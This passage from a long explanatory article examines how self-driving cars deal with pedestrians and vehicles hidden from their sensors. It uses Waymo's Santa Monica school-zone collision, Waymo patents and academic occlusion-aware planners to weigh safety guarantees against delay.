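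Video could settle much of this. Missy Cummings, a former senior safety adviser at NHTSA who heads a robotics center at George Mason University, told Axios that Waymo should share it. She wants to know, among other things, what the girl was doing before she emerged. The footage might show whether the car had a view of other children getting out of the queue, which would have been a strong warning even if the Suburban hid the girl.

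According to the questions reproduced in Waymo's reply, NHTSA asked for video from at least 30 seconds before contact, matched with the path the software planned, the movements it predicted for other road users, and the car's speed and acceleration. That record would show whether the car planned to hold 17 mph past the queue or reach 25 mph. The agency also asked how Waymo maps school zones and sets speeds in them, how its cars recognize children and groups of children, and how many times each car has driven through a school zone. The public copy of the reply leaves the answers blank.

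California's Department of Motor Vehicles and Highway Patrol also met with Waymo and reviewed the collision, a DMV spokesperson told KQED for *Waymo Under Federal Investigation After Robotaxi Strikes Child Outside Elementary School*. Neither federal investigation has produced a public conclusion. The NTSB has not named a probable cause. On November 9, *US Opens Probe into Waymo Vehicles Over School Bus Safety Violations* (2026), a Reuters report in Claims Journal, mentioned NHTSA's investigation but gave no outcome.

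### The price of slowing down

Mauricio Peña, Waymo's chief safety officer, reported to a Senate committee that the company's cars had been in 12 times fewer injury crashes with pedestrians than human drivers covering the same mileage on similar roads (*Written Testimony*, 2026). When Senator Ted Cruz raised the Santa Monica collision at the hearing, Peña replied that the car had caused less harm than a human driver would have, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *Senate Commerce Holds Long-Awaited AV Hearing*. Billy Riggs, who studies automated vehicles at the University of San Francisco, told KQED that Waymo's cars keep to the speed limit in school zones, unlike many people, and that a faster car would have done more damage.

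These are good reasons to prefer a Waymo to the typical driver, but they do not answer Koopman. An average over many millions of miles includes very few school queues. A fleet could be much safer than human drivers overall and still drive too fast past the places where children get out of cars.

A better reply is that cars would be very slow if engineers applied this caution everywhere. Suppose the running child from the earlier van example, who starts 1.5 m from the car's path, could come out of any gap in a row of parked vehicles. A car with a 0.3-second delay and 7 m/s² of braking could go no faster than about 7 mph if its front were never to hit the child, whenever they emerged. If the car passes only 1 m away, the limit drops to about 2 mph. On a mile of street lined with parked cars, driving at 7 mph instead of 25 adds about six minutes. Other drivers would tailgate or overtake, and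 passengers would choose a faster ride, perhaps with a worse driver.

Human drivers pass thousands of parked cars at normal speed, and almost always nobody runs out. An automated car's planner also has to decide which gaps to slow down for, and it will sometimes be wrong.

*Better Than Whom?* (2026), an article in the newsletter *Changing Lanes*, develops this reply further, though its author has considerable sympathy for Koopman's standard. Professional drivers differ in how cautious they are around schools and parked cars, and courts decide only after a crash which risks they should have foreseen. Engineers have to put a standard into software before any crash happens. If regulators define reasonable caution after each crash, they can always find that the car should have gone slower, and no company could show that its car drove well. Companies might then keep their cars off complicated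 streets. The author also warns that a higher standard could delay automated cars and leave more of the driving to people who are drunk, distracted or tired.

The article answers some of these objections. A car that meets the higher standard replaces drunk drivers just as well and also drives more carefully around children. The worry about hindsight is also weak on a street with a crossing guard, double-parked vehicles and children on the sidewalks, because an experienced driver would recognize those signs of danger before anyone ran out.

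Slowing down adds little delay there as well. Driving 100 m past a school queue at 12 mph instead of 17 takes about five more seconds, and the queue is there for only a short part of each school day. The estimate for Santa Monica suggests that even a drop to 15 mph would have been enough. Delay is a good argument against slowing for every parked car, but not against slowing for this queue.

Changing Lanes proposes firm requirements, written in advance, for settings that are easy to recognize, such as school zones during school hours and active construction sites. Elsewhere, companies would have to disclose what their cars perceived and did, and regulators would commit to not treating every bad outcome as proof of fault.

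Santa Monica already had a firm rule of that kind, a 15 mph limit. The car could have stopped in time at that speed, but the limit ended 40 ft before the place where the girl crossed. To cover her, it would have had to extend past the sign along the line of waiting cars.

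## Waymo's method of assuming hidden pedestrians at a crosswalk

Before one of its cars hit the girl in Santa Monica, Waymo had reported the three collisions in which a bus, a delivery truck and an SUV hid another road user. Two of those crashes happened in September 2023 and March 2024. Nyberg and colleagues date them to October 2023 and April 2024, when Waymo filed its reports with NHTSA. Waymo wrote the accounts of the collisions, which assign no blame.

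In the September crash, a Waymo had stopped at a stop sign in San Francisco while a city bus came through the intersection toward it. The Waymo set off while the bus was still passing, and a car hidden by the bus entered from the left at the same time. The Waymo and the car collided in the middle of the intersection. NHTSA's *Report 30270-6405* (2023) lists the Waymo's speed as 8 mph and records no injuries.

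The February crash happened at a four-way stop in the same city. A delivery truck was already crossing when the Waymo's turn came. As the Waymo passed the back of the truck, a cyclist riding behind the truck turned sharply left across the car's path. The Waymo braked hard but hit the cyclist, who had minor injuries. NHTSA's *Report 30270-7075* (2024) lists a speed of 11 mph. Waymo wrote that the cyclist had entered without stopping or yielding, but police were still investigating the cause when CBS News published *Waymo robotaxi collides with bicyclist in San Francisco's Potrero Hill neighborhood*.

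A crash in Phoenix followed the multiple-threat pattern, but with a car in place of the pedestrian. The Waymo was in the right-hand lane, and in the backed-up lane to its left, an SUV had stopped short of an intersection. An oncoming car turned left through the gap in front of the SUV, and the Waymo hit the turning car's passenger side. NHTSA's *Report 30270-7421* (2024) lists a speed of 25 mph, deployed airbags and one minor injury.

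With a 0.3-second delay and braking at 7 m/s², a car stops in about 2 m from 8 mph and 3 m from 11 mph. Driving a little slower would have made little difference in San Francisco, but waiting until the bus or truck moved away would have helped. In Phoenix the car needed about 12 m to stop, so slowing down beside the stopped SUV would have given it a better chance of stopping in time. In all three cases the software had to act before it detected anyone, and the reports do not describe what it assumed about the hidden areas.

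### Filling the crosswalk with people who may not exist

Waymo has patented a method for assuming that pedestrians may be hidden at a crosswalk. *Detecting potentially occluded objects for autonomous vehicles* (Iglesias, 2022) describes the method, which the company applied to patent in the US in August 2019. The patent was granted in June 2022. The European Patent Office's *Detecting Potentially Occluded Objects for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023) also lists a related US patent from September 2023.

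When the car approaches a crosswalk, the software divides the crosswalk into segments and creates a set of hypothetical pedestrians, each with a segment and a speed. It then moves them along the crosswalk. If a hypothetical pedestrian should be in a segment that the sensors can see, but they detect nobody there, the software deletes that pedestrian. The planner uses the remaining ones to control the car, for example by yielding to them as it would to detected people.

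Suppose a 7.5 m crosswalk is divided into five 1.5 m segments, numbered from the right-hand curb. A truck parked at that curb hides segments 1 and 2. The software places two pedestrians at the curb side of each segment, both walking away from the curb. One walks at 0.75 m/s and crosses a segment in two seconds, while the other walks at 1.5 m/s and takes one second. A real system would also include people walking the other way.

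| Time | Segments hidden | Pedestrians deleted | Pedestrians left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 1 and 2 | All six in segments 3 to 5 | Slow and fast in 1, slow and fast in 2 |
| 1 s | 1 and 2 | Fast one who started in 2 and should now be in 3 | Slow in 1, slow and fast in 2 |
| 2 s | 1 and 2 | Slow one who started in 2 and fast one who started in 1, both due in 3 | Slow in 2 |
| 3 s | 1 | Slow one in 2, which is now in view | None |

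The software ruled out three of the four hidden pedestrians without any view behind the truck. If they had existed, they would have walked into view by then. The empty crosswalk was evidence only because the software assumed that hidden people move, since a person standing still would have stayed out of view.

The method in an older patent, *Safely navigating crosswalks*, does not use this evidence. It gives each sampled point on the crosswalk a probability of being hidden, updates those probabilities as the car gets closer, and changes the car's speed when one of them meets a threshold. In the example, segment 1 remains hidden after three seconds, so a rule based only on what is hidden could still slow the car.

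### What the example leaves out

A real pedestrian can step off the sidewalk at any time, so the software has to keep adding hypothetical pedestrians at any curb it cannot see. Whether the car must slow down for a new one depends on the speed the software assumes for that pedestrian.

Suppose a car starts 40 m from the crosswalk at 20 mph. After three seconds it is 13 m away and can still stop, which takes 8.4 m. If it continues, its front reaches the crosswalk in 1.5 seconds and its rear clears it in 2. The car's path begins 4 m from the curb. A pedestrian who has just arrived at the curb and walks at 1.5 m/s would take 2.7 seconds to reach that path, so the car can continue at 20 mph. A child running at 2.8 m/s would take 1.4 seconds and get there at about the same time as the car.

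Assuming steady walking speeds also fails to account for people who pause. Suppose someone stops behind the truck, 1.5 m from the curb, to check for traffic. After three seconds they are still there, but the software has deleted both hypothetical pedestrians that started nearby. If the person then sets off at 1.5 m/s, they reach the car's path in 1.7 seconds, while the car is still passing. Engineers can account for this by including a speed of zero, but the software can delete a hypothetical pedestrian who never moves only when the car can see the spot.

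The method also needs a crosswalk, which the software usually gets from its map, so it would not have assumed a hidden pedestrian where the Santa Monica girl crossed. None of the three earlier collisions involved a pedestrian.

Waymo's patent does not prove that its cars use this method, and they may run something different or better. *Method of handling occlusions at intersections in operation of autonomous vehicle* (Bardapurkar, Carr and colleagues, 2022), a patent granted three weeks before Waymo's to Argo AI, a self-driving company that has since closed, describes a similar system. It places a phantom obstacle behind whatever blocks the view at an intersection, then slows or stops the car until the software has ruled the obstacle out or found a speed that avoids it.

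Waymo's public descriptions of its cars are clearer about detecting pedestrians than about assuming hidden ones. *Utilizing key point and pose estimation* (2022) explains that Waymo's software locates points on the body, which helps it recognize a person from just an arm or a leg between two vehicles. This can help the car recognize a person sooner, but only once a limb is visible.

### Speeds and probabilities from the fleet

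Later Waymo applications address how fast hidden people move and how likely they are to be there, both of which the crosswalk method needs. In *Using Distributions for Characteristics of Hypothetical Occluded Objects for Autonomous Vehicles* (2023), the company proposes taking speeds from its fleet's observations. For a given place, servers sort the speeds of past road users into ranges, calculate the share in each, and attach the result to the map. A car that cannot see the place then uses those figures to choose a speed for its hypothetical road user. The figures can vary with the time of day, the weather or the state of a traffic light.

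The method also covers vehicles and cyclists. The software can place a hypothetical car at the point where the edge of the automated car's view meets a lane leading toward its path. At the San Francisco stop sign, that point would have been behind the bus.

One option in the application is to use the average speed, which would be a poor choice near a school. If 95 percent of people at a crossing walk at 1.4 m/s and 5 percent run at 2.8 m/s, the average is 1.47 m/s, and the software would plan as if nobody ran. Another option is to give the prediction software the full range of speeds and how common each one is, so that it accounts for the runners.

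*Probabilistic Prediction of Occluded Pedestrians and Other Animate Objects in Automotive Environments* (Zhang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes how to estimate the probability that a person is in an area the car can't see. The European Patent Office published this Waymo patent application in May 2026. The method uses two neural networks. Engineers take recorded scenes in which they know where a person was, shift that person's position at random, and train a "teacher" network to undo the shifts using the lanes and the other objects in the scene. The teacher learns where people tend to be, then assigns probabilities to the hidden parts of other scenes. The car runs a "student" network trained to reproduce these probabilities.

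The car takes avoiding action when the probability of a hidden pedestrian at some spot passes a threshold, which can depend on the spot's distance or the condition of the road surface. The method does not need a crosswalk and could in principle flag a queue of cars outside a school. But the teacher model is trained on people the fleet has detected, so it may underestimate the risk in places where people are usually out of sight until the last second.

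### Scoring the risk

The software must also calculate how much each hypothetical road user should slow the car. Moller, Trauth and Betz (2024), in *Overcoming Blind Spots*, built a module that can be added to an existing planner. It identifies where road users could be hidden, predicts how they would move, and scores each possible path for the car by how dangerous an encounter with them would be.

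Such a score usually combines the chance that someone is there, the time before they and the car would meet, and the harm if they did. A simple version is

risk = p · w²

where *p* is the chance that someone steps out and *w* is the speed at which the car would hit them. The time available is contained in *w*, because a car with enough time to stop has an impact speed of zero. Squaring *w* reflects the energy of the impact.

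In the Santa Monica estimates, *w* is 21 mph for an automated car approaching at 25 mph, 13 mph for one at 20 mph, and zero for one at 16 mph. Suppose the slow stretch is 50 m long and the engineers count each second of delay as one point. The table adds delay and risk for an ordinary parked van and a school queue, using invented rates of one child stepping out per 1,000 passes for the van and one per 50 for the queue.

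| Speed | Delay | Total for parked van | Total for school queue |
|---|---|---|---|
| 25 mph | 0 s | 0.4 | 8.8 |
| 20 mph | 1.1 s | 1.3 | 4.5 |
| 16 mph | 2.5 s | 2.5 | 2.5 |

The planner picks the speed with the lowest total, so it passes the van at 25 mph and the queue at 16 mph. Only *p* differs between the two cases. This lets a planner slow down for some hidden places and not for others, which is what Waymo's critics wanted at the school. But the speed it picks for the van carries a calculated one-in-1,000 chance of hitting a child at 21 mph. Most people would think a second of a passenger's time is worth far less than these weights imply. Raising the weight on harm tenfold would slow the car to 16 mph for the van too.

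### Too many imaginary people

Setting *p* to 1 everywhere removes the need to estimate it, but the car may then get stuck. In the crosswalk example, if the planner must yield to every hypothetical pedestrian who could step out, the car stops before the crosswalk. The truck still hides segment 1 from there, so the software keeps adding new hypothetical pedestrians at the curb, and the car waits until the truck leaves.

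Zhang, Steinhauser and colleagues describe this kind of deadlock in work on automated shuttle buses, which must pass bus stops and crosswalks where much of the view is blocked. If the software assumes that hidden people could appear at any moment at top speed, the bus may never find a safe time to go. Their planner instead gives each hypothetical pedestrian a probability of appearing and weighs that probability against the drawbacks of waiting.

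Wang, Burger and Stiller, in *Reasoning about Potential Hidden Traffic Participants by Tracking Occluded Areas*, point out that planners that minimize the probability of a crash cannot guarantee safety. Nyberg and colleagues keep the worst-case guarantee but plan for what the car may see next, which lets it slow down less.

Another remedy is to assume hidden road users only where they are likely to be. Andersson and Hellring (2025) do this with a road map in *Risk assessment for autonomous vehicles in occluded areas*, a master's thesis at Chalmers University of Technology in Sweden, and estimate the probability that each hypothetical road user could reach a given patch of road in time. They warn that unrealistic road users make a car drive in ways that other drivers don't expect, which can itself cause crashes. They would leave out, for example, a vehicle on the wrong side of the road or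 a pedestrian coming out from behind a moving vehicle in the middle of the road.

Both are improbable, as they say, but the girl in Santa Monica came out from a queue in the opposite lane, and the driver in Phoenix cut through stopped traffic. A fixed rule about which places are plausible can easily exclude such cases. Assigning them a low probability that rises when traffic has stopped or a school is nearby would keep them in without leaving the car stuck at every junction.

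### A risk map learned from Waymo's data

A neural network can learn in advance which parts of the road are risky when the view is blocked, instead of assuming individual hidden road users while the car is driving. Jia, Su and colleagues (2026) at Fudan University did this in *Learning A Unified Risk Map for Autonomous Driving in Partially Observable Environments*, using the Waymo Open Motion Dataset, a public collection of recorded traffic scenes. Waymo supplied the data but had no part in the method.

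The map divides the road into half-meter squares and gives each a risk between 0 and 1. Part of the score measures how much traffic is likely to pass through the square. The rest depends on whether a vehicle, hidden or visible, would come too close to where the car plans to be at that moment. The planner multiplies the risk at each point by the car's speed squared, much like the formula above, and weighs this penalty against smoothness, progress toward the goal and distance from visible obstacles.

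Recorded traffic contains few near misses with hidden vehicles, so the researchers created more. They took 1,000 training scenes and placed extra vehicles at random positions and speeds on stretches of lane that the car could not see. A diffusion model, a network that generates realistic movement by removing noise step by step, then drove these vehicles. The researchers guided the model toward conflicts with the car and penalized it when vehicles left the road. In a test on 100 other scenes, the average time to collision fell from 70 seconds in the original recordings to 25 seconds in the altered ones. The generated vehicles stayed on the road 92 percent of the time, compared with 81 percent for vehicles that held their speed.

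The main test used the same 100 scenes, in which hidden road users had come into conflict with the recording car. Each planner chose only the car's speed along the recorded path. Time to collision is how long two road users would take to collide if neither changed speed or direction, so higher is better. The minimum time to collision is the lowest value in each scene, averaged over all scenes.

| Planner | Minimum time to collision | Average time to collision | Frames with under 3 s to collision | Risk score |
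|---|---|---|---|---|
| Detection only | 3.59 s | 7.59 s | 16.3 | 1.38 |
| Predicts the paths of hidden vehicles | 4.32 s | 13.16 s | 14.4 | 1.24 |
| Limits speed by where hidden vehicles could reach | 4.37 s | 9.09 s | 10.6 | 0.30 |
| Risk map, recorded scenes only | 4.91 s | 11.57 s | 10.0 | 0.71 |
| Risk map, with generated vehicles | 7.72 s | 35.14 s | 5.4 | 0.68 |

The detection-only planner, which is the same planner without the penalty for hidden risk, did worst on every measure. At ten frames a second, it spent about 1.6 seconds of each eight-second scene within three seconds of a collision, compared with about half a second for the full method. In one scene, the car is turning left as two vehicles approach, and the first hides the second, much as the bus hid what was behind it in San Francisco. The detection-only planner can't respond to the hidden vehicle until it appears, while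 the planner with the risk map slows earlier.

The generated vehicles mattered more than the map itself. The map raised the minimum time to collision by 1.3 seconds over detection alone when trained only on recorded scenes, and by 4.1 seconds when trained with the generated vehicles as well.

Jia and colleagues give no figures for progress, such as travel time, average speed or distance covered. This is a serious gap because a car that drives slowly past every corner will usually score well on time to collision. They suggest that the speed-limiting planner had the lowest risk score because it drove slowly. Slow driving could also explain their own planner's long times to collision, and their results don't rule this out.

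The test also measured margins rather than crashes, and the other road users could not react to the car's new speed. The extra vehicles in the training scenes all started in lanes, so the network had no generated examples of a child stepping out from behind a van. Such examples would be harder to generate because a pedestrian can start from almost anywhere along the curb and doesn't have to follow a lane.

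## Guaranteeing a stop behind the crest of a hill

Nyberg and colleagues tested their worst-case planner in simulation on a car approaching the crest of a hill, where a vehicle might be stopped just over the top. The planner computes the smoothest and fastest drive that rules out a collision with anything hidden, as long as other road users stay within set limits.

The car starts at 14 m/s (31 mph) and aims for 15 m/s (34 mph). At first it can see 50 m of road, as far as the crest. This distance shrinks to 15 m as the car approaches the crest, then stays at 15 m because the road keeps curving away from the car.

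The car can brake at up to 5 m/s² after a delay of 0.2 seconds, the time between one plan and the next. From 15 m/s it takes 25.5 m to stop. That is about half the distance it can see at the start, but 10.5 m more than the 15 m it can see on the crest. With a 15 m view, the safe-speed formula gives a maximum of about 11.3 m/s (25 mph). The crest is far sharper than Texas's design guidance would allow for a speed of 15 m/s.

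### Every place a hidden vehicle could be

The planner relies on reachable sets, which contain every position a road user could occupy at a given time under stated limits on speed and acceleration. In the crest test, other vehicles only drive forward, go no faster than 20 m/s, accelerate at up to 3 m/s² and brake at up to 8 m/s². If the car detects a vehicle 20 m ahead moving at 10 m/s, that vehicle will be between 26 and 31.5 m from the car's present position one second later. After two seconds the range is 26.25 to 46 m. A car that can always stop short of the near end of the range will not run into the vehicle, as long as the vehicle stays within the limits.

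The software assumes that something could be at any position the car cannot see, and that it could move forward at any speed up to the limit. It expands the set of possible positions as time passes, and uses each new view to remove those the car can now see are empty, as in Waymo's crosswalk method. *Share the Unseen* (Nyberg, Gaspar Sánchez and colleagues, 2024) describes this cycle.

For example, a truck drives along a street at 12 m/s and hides 20 m of the far lane, where traffic comes the other way at up to 15 m/s. The table lists positions along the far lane, increasing in the direction of its traffic. The car can see that the rest of the lane from 0 to 100 m is empty.

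| Time | Truck hides | Hidden vehicles could have reached | Where one could still be |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 s | 60–80 m | | 60–80 m |
| 1 s | 48–68 m | 60–95 m | 60–68 m |
| 2 s | 36–56 m | 60–83 m | Nowhere |

After two seconds the truck still hides 20 m of the lane, but nothing can be there, because a vehicle would have had to reverse or drive through visible road without being seen.

Orzechowski, Meyer and Lauer (2018), in *Tackling Occlusions & Limited Sensor Range with Set-based Safety Verification*, placed an imaginary obstacle at each relevant edge of the car's view and computed everywhere it could go. Their method did not use information from earlier views. Gaspar Sanchez, Nyberg and colleagues (2022) extended it to do so in *Foresee the Unseen*.

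A car that remembers what it saw earlier can sometimes avoid stopping. In a simulated left turn in *Share the Unseen*, a car without memory came to a full stop and kept waiting after the vehicle blocking its path had gone, because another might have been hidden behind it. With memory, the car only slowed down. In *Worst-Case Hidden-Vehicle Trajectory Search in Spatiotemporal Occlusion Regions*, Tan, Lei and Ukkusuri (2026) found that checking possible hidden road users against 20 earlier frames instead of one ruled out about 18 percent more of them in eight scenes from Waymo's public recordings.

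The researchers then searched for the most dangerous hidden vehicle possible in each scene. In six scenes they found one that would have hit the car if the car had kept to its plan, but the car could avoid all six by reacting. The sample is small and the search could have missed worse cases, but the result suggests that a car often needs only to make sure it can still avoid a collision if a hidden vehicle appears.

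Memory helps much less at a crest, because the hill stays in place and a stopped vehicle can remain hidden until the car is 15 m from it. The hidden area therefore always begins at the edge of the view and recedes only as the car advances.

*Robust MPC-based Trajectory Planning for Autonomous Driving under Occlusion* (Tian and Swaminathan, 2025) shrinks the hidden area further by assuming that vehicles hidden at an intersection keep moving. Its planner can treat a lane as clear before the car has seen all of it, and it cut the collision rate in simulations from over 10 percent to zero. The assumption is reasonable at a busy intersection but would be dangerous at a crest, where the hazard is a vehicle that has stopped. The method also ignores any hidden stretch too short for a 3 m vehicle plus a small margin, although a motorcycle would fit. *Foresee the Unseen* avoids this problem by treating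 hidden road users as points, which fit in a stretch of any length.

### One expected future and every possible one

As a car approaches the crest of a hill, more road comes into view, and that road is usually empty. A planner that didn't account for the improving view would have to plan a stop before the crest, because something could be standing just beyond it. Nyberg and colleagues account for it by testing each step of a possible plan against two conditions.

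Under the "hope" condition, the step must be collision-free in the expected future, where visible vehicles hold their speed and no hidden vehicle appears. Under the "prepare" condition, the car must still be able to stop safely from the end of the step, whatever other road users do within the limits. The emergency stop, or fallback, is one 0.2-second planning cycle followed by full braking.

A step that leaves the car 20 m from the crest at 14 m/s fails the "prepare" condition because the car would need 22.4 m to stop. At 12 m/s, it would need 16.8 m, so the step would pass.

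The test is stricter for the first step, which the car carries out before its sensors can show whether the expected future comes true. The planner checks that step and its fallback against everything that could happen from the present moment, without assuming any new view. It can assume a new view for later steps because the car will have replanned many times before reaching them.

The planner builds its plans as a tree. From the car's present state, it generates 128 possible speed changes. Half end at speeds spread evenly between 0 and 15 m/s, and the other half reach 15 m/s at different times. The planner drops those that fail either condition and extends each of the others with 128 more, until the tree has five levels covering five seconds.

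Keeping every branch would produce more than 34 billion plans, so after each level the planner sorts the plans into 32 groups by speed and keeps only the best-scoring plan in each. This leaves at most about 16,500 steps to generate. Pruning may discard the best plan overall, but the researchers accept this because the right balance between comfort and speed is a matter of judgment and pruning does not weaken the safety conditions.

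The cost of a plan adds up two penalties over time:

cost per second = j² + (v − 15)²

Here *v* is the speed and *j* is the jerk, the rate at which acceleration changes. The planner chooses the best-scoring complete plan, the car follows it for 0.2 seconds, and the planner starts again. If no plan meets the conditions, the car carries out the fallback from the previous round. In *Occlusion-Aware Contingency Safety-Critical Planning for Autonomous Vehicles*, Zheng, Yang and colleagues (2025) optimize the fallback path together with the main one instead of relying on a fixed emergency stop.

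### Three planners at the crest

Nyberg and colleagues compared three versions of their planner, each on an empty road and with a stationary vehicle hidden beyond the crest. The version that made no allowance for hidden vehicles kept the car close to 15 m/s, too fast to stop in time. If the car first detected the vehicle from 15 m away, it would have crashed into it at about 10 m/s (23 mph).

The second version added a safety filter, a separate check that allows a plan if a safe fallback exists and otherwise takes control. The filter did nothing for the first two seconds and then braked hard, whether or not there was a vehicle ahead. The car stopped just in time if there was one, and otherwise accelerated rapidly until the filter restrained it again.

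The full method slowed the car before the filter would have had to act, and the car still stopped in time when there was a hidden vehicle.

If a car holds 15 m/s, its view becomes shorter than its stopping distance after 24.5 m. A car that waits until then to slow down has to brake at about 4.7 m/s², nearly its limit, to keep its stopping distance within the shrinking view. A car that starts slowing at once needs only about 1 m/s² to reach 11.3 m/s by the time its view is down to 15 m.

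The cost formula favors gentle braking. Going from steady speed to full braking in half a second adds 50 points for jerk, while easing to a deceleration of 1 m/s² in the same time adds only 2. Driving 1 m/s below the target speed adds one point per second. The planner with the filter uses the same formula, but it ignores hidden vehicles when it chooses a plan, so it does not account for the hard braking that may follow. Braking hard when the road is empty also risks a rear-end collision.

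To slow early, the car must know the shape of the road in advance, which in practice would mean having a map. If the map left out the crest, the car could still measure its shrinking view and stop in time, but it would brake late, as the car with the filter did.

The test covers one hill and two situations, and the researchers plot speeds but don't give travel times. Driving at 11.3 m/s instead of 15 m/s adds about 2.2 seconds per 100 m. The car loses this time on every crest as sharp as this one, including the great majority with nothing behind them.

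### Why the guarantee holds and where it lapses

The car starts with a fallback that the planner has already checked. In each round, either the planner finds a new first step with its own safe fallback or the car uses the old fallback, so the car always has a safe stop available. This guarantee assumes that the car starts in a safe state and that the reachable sets include everything that can happen.

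Nyberg and colleagues assume that the car correctly and instantly detects everything in its line of sight. But a stopped vehicle's roof appears first over a crest, and the software may need several frames to confirm it. If the total delay were 0.5 seconds instead of 0.2, a car at 11.3 m/s would hit the vehicle at about 5.8 m/s (13 mph), and the safe speed would fall to 10 m/s. The researchers suggest subtracting a small margin from the assumed sight distance. A margin of 2 m would lower the safe speed to 10.4 m/s.

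Theunisse (2024), in *Evaluating Set-based Occlusion-Aware Planners in Traffic Scenarios with Perception Uncertainties*, tried the method with memory on a small wheeled robot with real lidar. With margins for errors in sensing, position and steering, the robot became much more cautious. The table shows the smallest gap between two vehicles that it would use to cross an intersection:

| | Without memory | With memory |
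|---|---|---|
| No margins for error | 3.9 m | 2.7 m |
| Margins for error | 6.7 m | 4.7 m |

Memory cut the gap by about 30 percent in both cases, but the margins more than offset this gain. Errors in working out what the robot could see generally delayed it the most.

Margins do not help when the sensor misses a vehicle altogether, which rarely happened. Memory then makes the mistake worse, because the software marks the vehicle's spot as empty and also rules out a vehicle in the space that vehicle would move into. It does not reverse this when the lidar detects the vehicle again. Theunisse proposes adding such detections back to the set of possible hidden vehicles.

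The guarantee also covers only road users who keep to the assumed limits. *On a Formal Model of Safe and Scalable Self-driving Cars* (2017) points out that some limit is unavoidable, because if a car hidden by a building could be going at any speed, pulling out in front of it would never be safe. At the crest, the danger comes from a hidden vehicle that reverses or drives toward the car, not from one that speeds away. On a narrow road with oncoming traffic, the German rule of stopping within half the visible distance would limit the car to 7.7 m/s.

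Engineers can tighten the limits for visible drivers. *Safe and Nonconservative Contingency Planning for Autonomous Vehicles* (Yang, Zheng and colleagues, 2025) estimates what each visible driver is likely to do from how that driver has accelerated and steered so far. A hidden driver has no such record, but *Mind the Unknown* (Nyberg, 2025), a doctoral thesis, narrows the possible speeds of hidden vehicles on highways. For example, a car that has stayed hidden behind a moving truck for ten seconds must be going about as fast as the truck.

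The guarantee also depends on how hard the car itself can brake. At the 3.4 m/s² deceleration that Texas assumes for wet roads, stopping from 11.3 m/s takes 21 m, which is 6 m farther than the car can see. The planner would have to lower its braking limit in the rain.

The simulated car drives in a single lane and controls only its speed, so the test involves no crossing traffic and no pedestrians stepping in from the side. Stopping also provides only limited safety, because other road users may still hit a stopped car, as Zhang and Fisac (2021) note in *Safe Occlusion-aware Autonomous Driving via Game-Theoretic Active Perception*. A car stopped behind the crest is hidden from the next driver.

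### Accepting a small chance of a collision

Wang, Jia and colleagues (2025) trade certainty for speed in *Safe Driving in Occluded Environments*. Their controller keeps the probability of avoiding a collision at or above 1 − ε, where engineers choose the tolerance ε.

To estimate that probability, the researchers simulate many drives from each combination of position and speed. Pedestrians step out from behind a parked truck at random times, and the simulated car holds its speed until it sees one, then brakes. The researchers record the share of drives without a collision over ten seconds in a table, which the car consults as it drives.

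If the probability *Ψ* in the table is high enough, the car keeps cruising. Otherwise the controller picks the acceleration *u* closest to the cruise setting that satisfies

(dΨ/dv)·u + (dΨ/dp)·v ≥ −0.2·(Ψ − (1 − ε))

The left side is the rate at which safety changes as the car's speed *v* and position *p* change. Suppose the target is 95 percent and the table gives 93 percent. Safety must then rise by at least 0.4 percentage points per second. If each extra meter per second of speed lowers safety by 5 points and each meter closer to the truck lowers it by 1 point, a car moving at 6 m/s has to brake at about 1.3 m/s².

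The researchers prove that if the car starts with enough safety and always meets this condition, the probability of avoiding a collision stays at or above the target. They then compared the controller with five others in CARLA, a driving simulator, with pedestrians who walked out at 1 m/s. Here are averages over five combinations of starting distance and speed, with 50 drives for each:

| Controller | Drives without a collision | Travel time |
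|---|---|---|
| Probabilistic controller (ε of 5 or 10 percent) | 99% | 21.6 s |
| Brakes whenever there is any risk | 99% | 37.7 s |
| Always stops at the crossing | 96% | 29.9 s |
| Reachable sets for hidden pedestrians | 89% | 33.6 s |
| Constant speed until a pedestrian appears | 80% | 17.7 s |
| TransFuser, a trained neural network | 63% | 22.6 s |

The probabilistic controller was as safe as the one that braked for any risk, and it took 43 percent less time. The controller based on reachable sets collided in about one drive in nine because its model of the car's motion was slightly wrong, so an inaccurate model can also break a worst-case guarantee. This controller uses a different method from the crest planner, and nobody has tested the two side by side.

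The probabilistic controller also depends on an estimate of how often people step out. Wang and colleagues drew the pedestrians in their tests from the same distribution they had used to build the table, so the results do not show how well the controller works when that estimate is wrong.

The 5 percent tolerance is also very loose for real streets. A fleet that passed a million trucks like this one could hit 50,000 people and still meet its target. A stricter tolerance is harder to verify, because estimating a one-in-a-million risk by random simulation takes millions of simulated drives for every position and speed in the table.

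Whether the car slowed down at the crest would depend on the tolerance. If one such crest in 10,000 hid a stopped vehicle, a controller with a 5 percent tolerance could cross all of them at 15 m/s.

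## Pulling out of a blind driveway or alley

A car leaving a blind driveway may see too little of the road even when stopped, whereas a car approaching a crest can slow down until its view is long enough. The car in the driveway can see more only by moving forward, which puts its front end in the path of the traffic it is trying to detect. Drivers on the road cannot see the car either, so they have no reason to slow down.

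Street designers try to prevent blocked views. *Visibility/Sight Distance*, from NACTO, an association of American city transportation officials, treats sight distance as central to the safety of both driveways and intersections. It recommends designing intersections so that people can make eye contact. Many driveways and alleys have a wall or a tall hedge on either side that keeps people from seeing each other.

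### How far the nose must stick out

How much of the road a car can see from an alley depends on where its sensors are. In *Deadlock-Free Planner for Occluded Intersections Using Estimated Visibility of Hidden Vehicles*, Narksri, Takeuchi and colleagues (2021) at Nagoya University in Japan work out the view from the geometry of the walls. Their formula can be written as

V = w·(1 + r/z)

Here *V* is the visible distance along the road, measured from the middle of the alley. The sensor is *w* meters to the side of the wall and *z* meters behind the wall's end, and the approaching vehicle drives *r* meters beyond the wall's end. When the sensor reaches the end of the wall, *z* is zero and the whole road comes into view.

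Suppose an alley is 4 m wide, its walls run right up to the road, and the car is in the middle, so *w* is 2 m. The center line of passing traffic is 2 m from the walls. The roof position in the table, 2 m behind the front bumper, is the one the Nagoya researchers used. The position of the door pillar, where Tesla puts its side cameras, is an assumption.

| Sensor | Distance behind bumper | View with the nose level with the walls | Nose past the walls for a 50 m view |
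|---|---|---|---|
| Front bumper | 0 m | Whole road | None |
| Roof | 2 m | 4 m | 1.9 m |
| Door pillar | 2.5 m | 3.6 m | 2.4 m |

A 50 m view gives 3.7 seconds' warning of a car at 30 mph. To get that view, the car with the roof sensor has to put its nose 1.9 m into the road. A passing car 1.8 m wide would hit the nose, because its near side would be 1.1 m from the walls. A human driver, whose eyes are also about 2 m behind the bumper, has the same problem but can lean forward.

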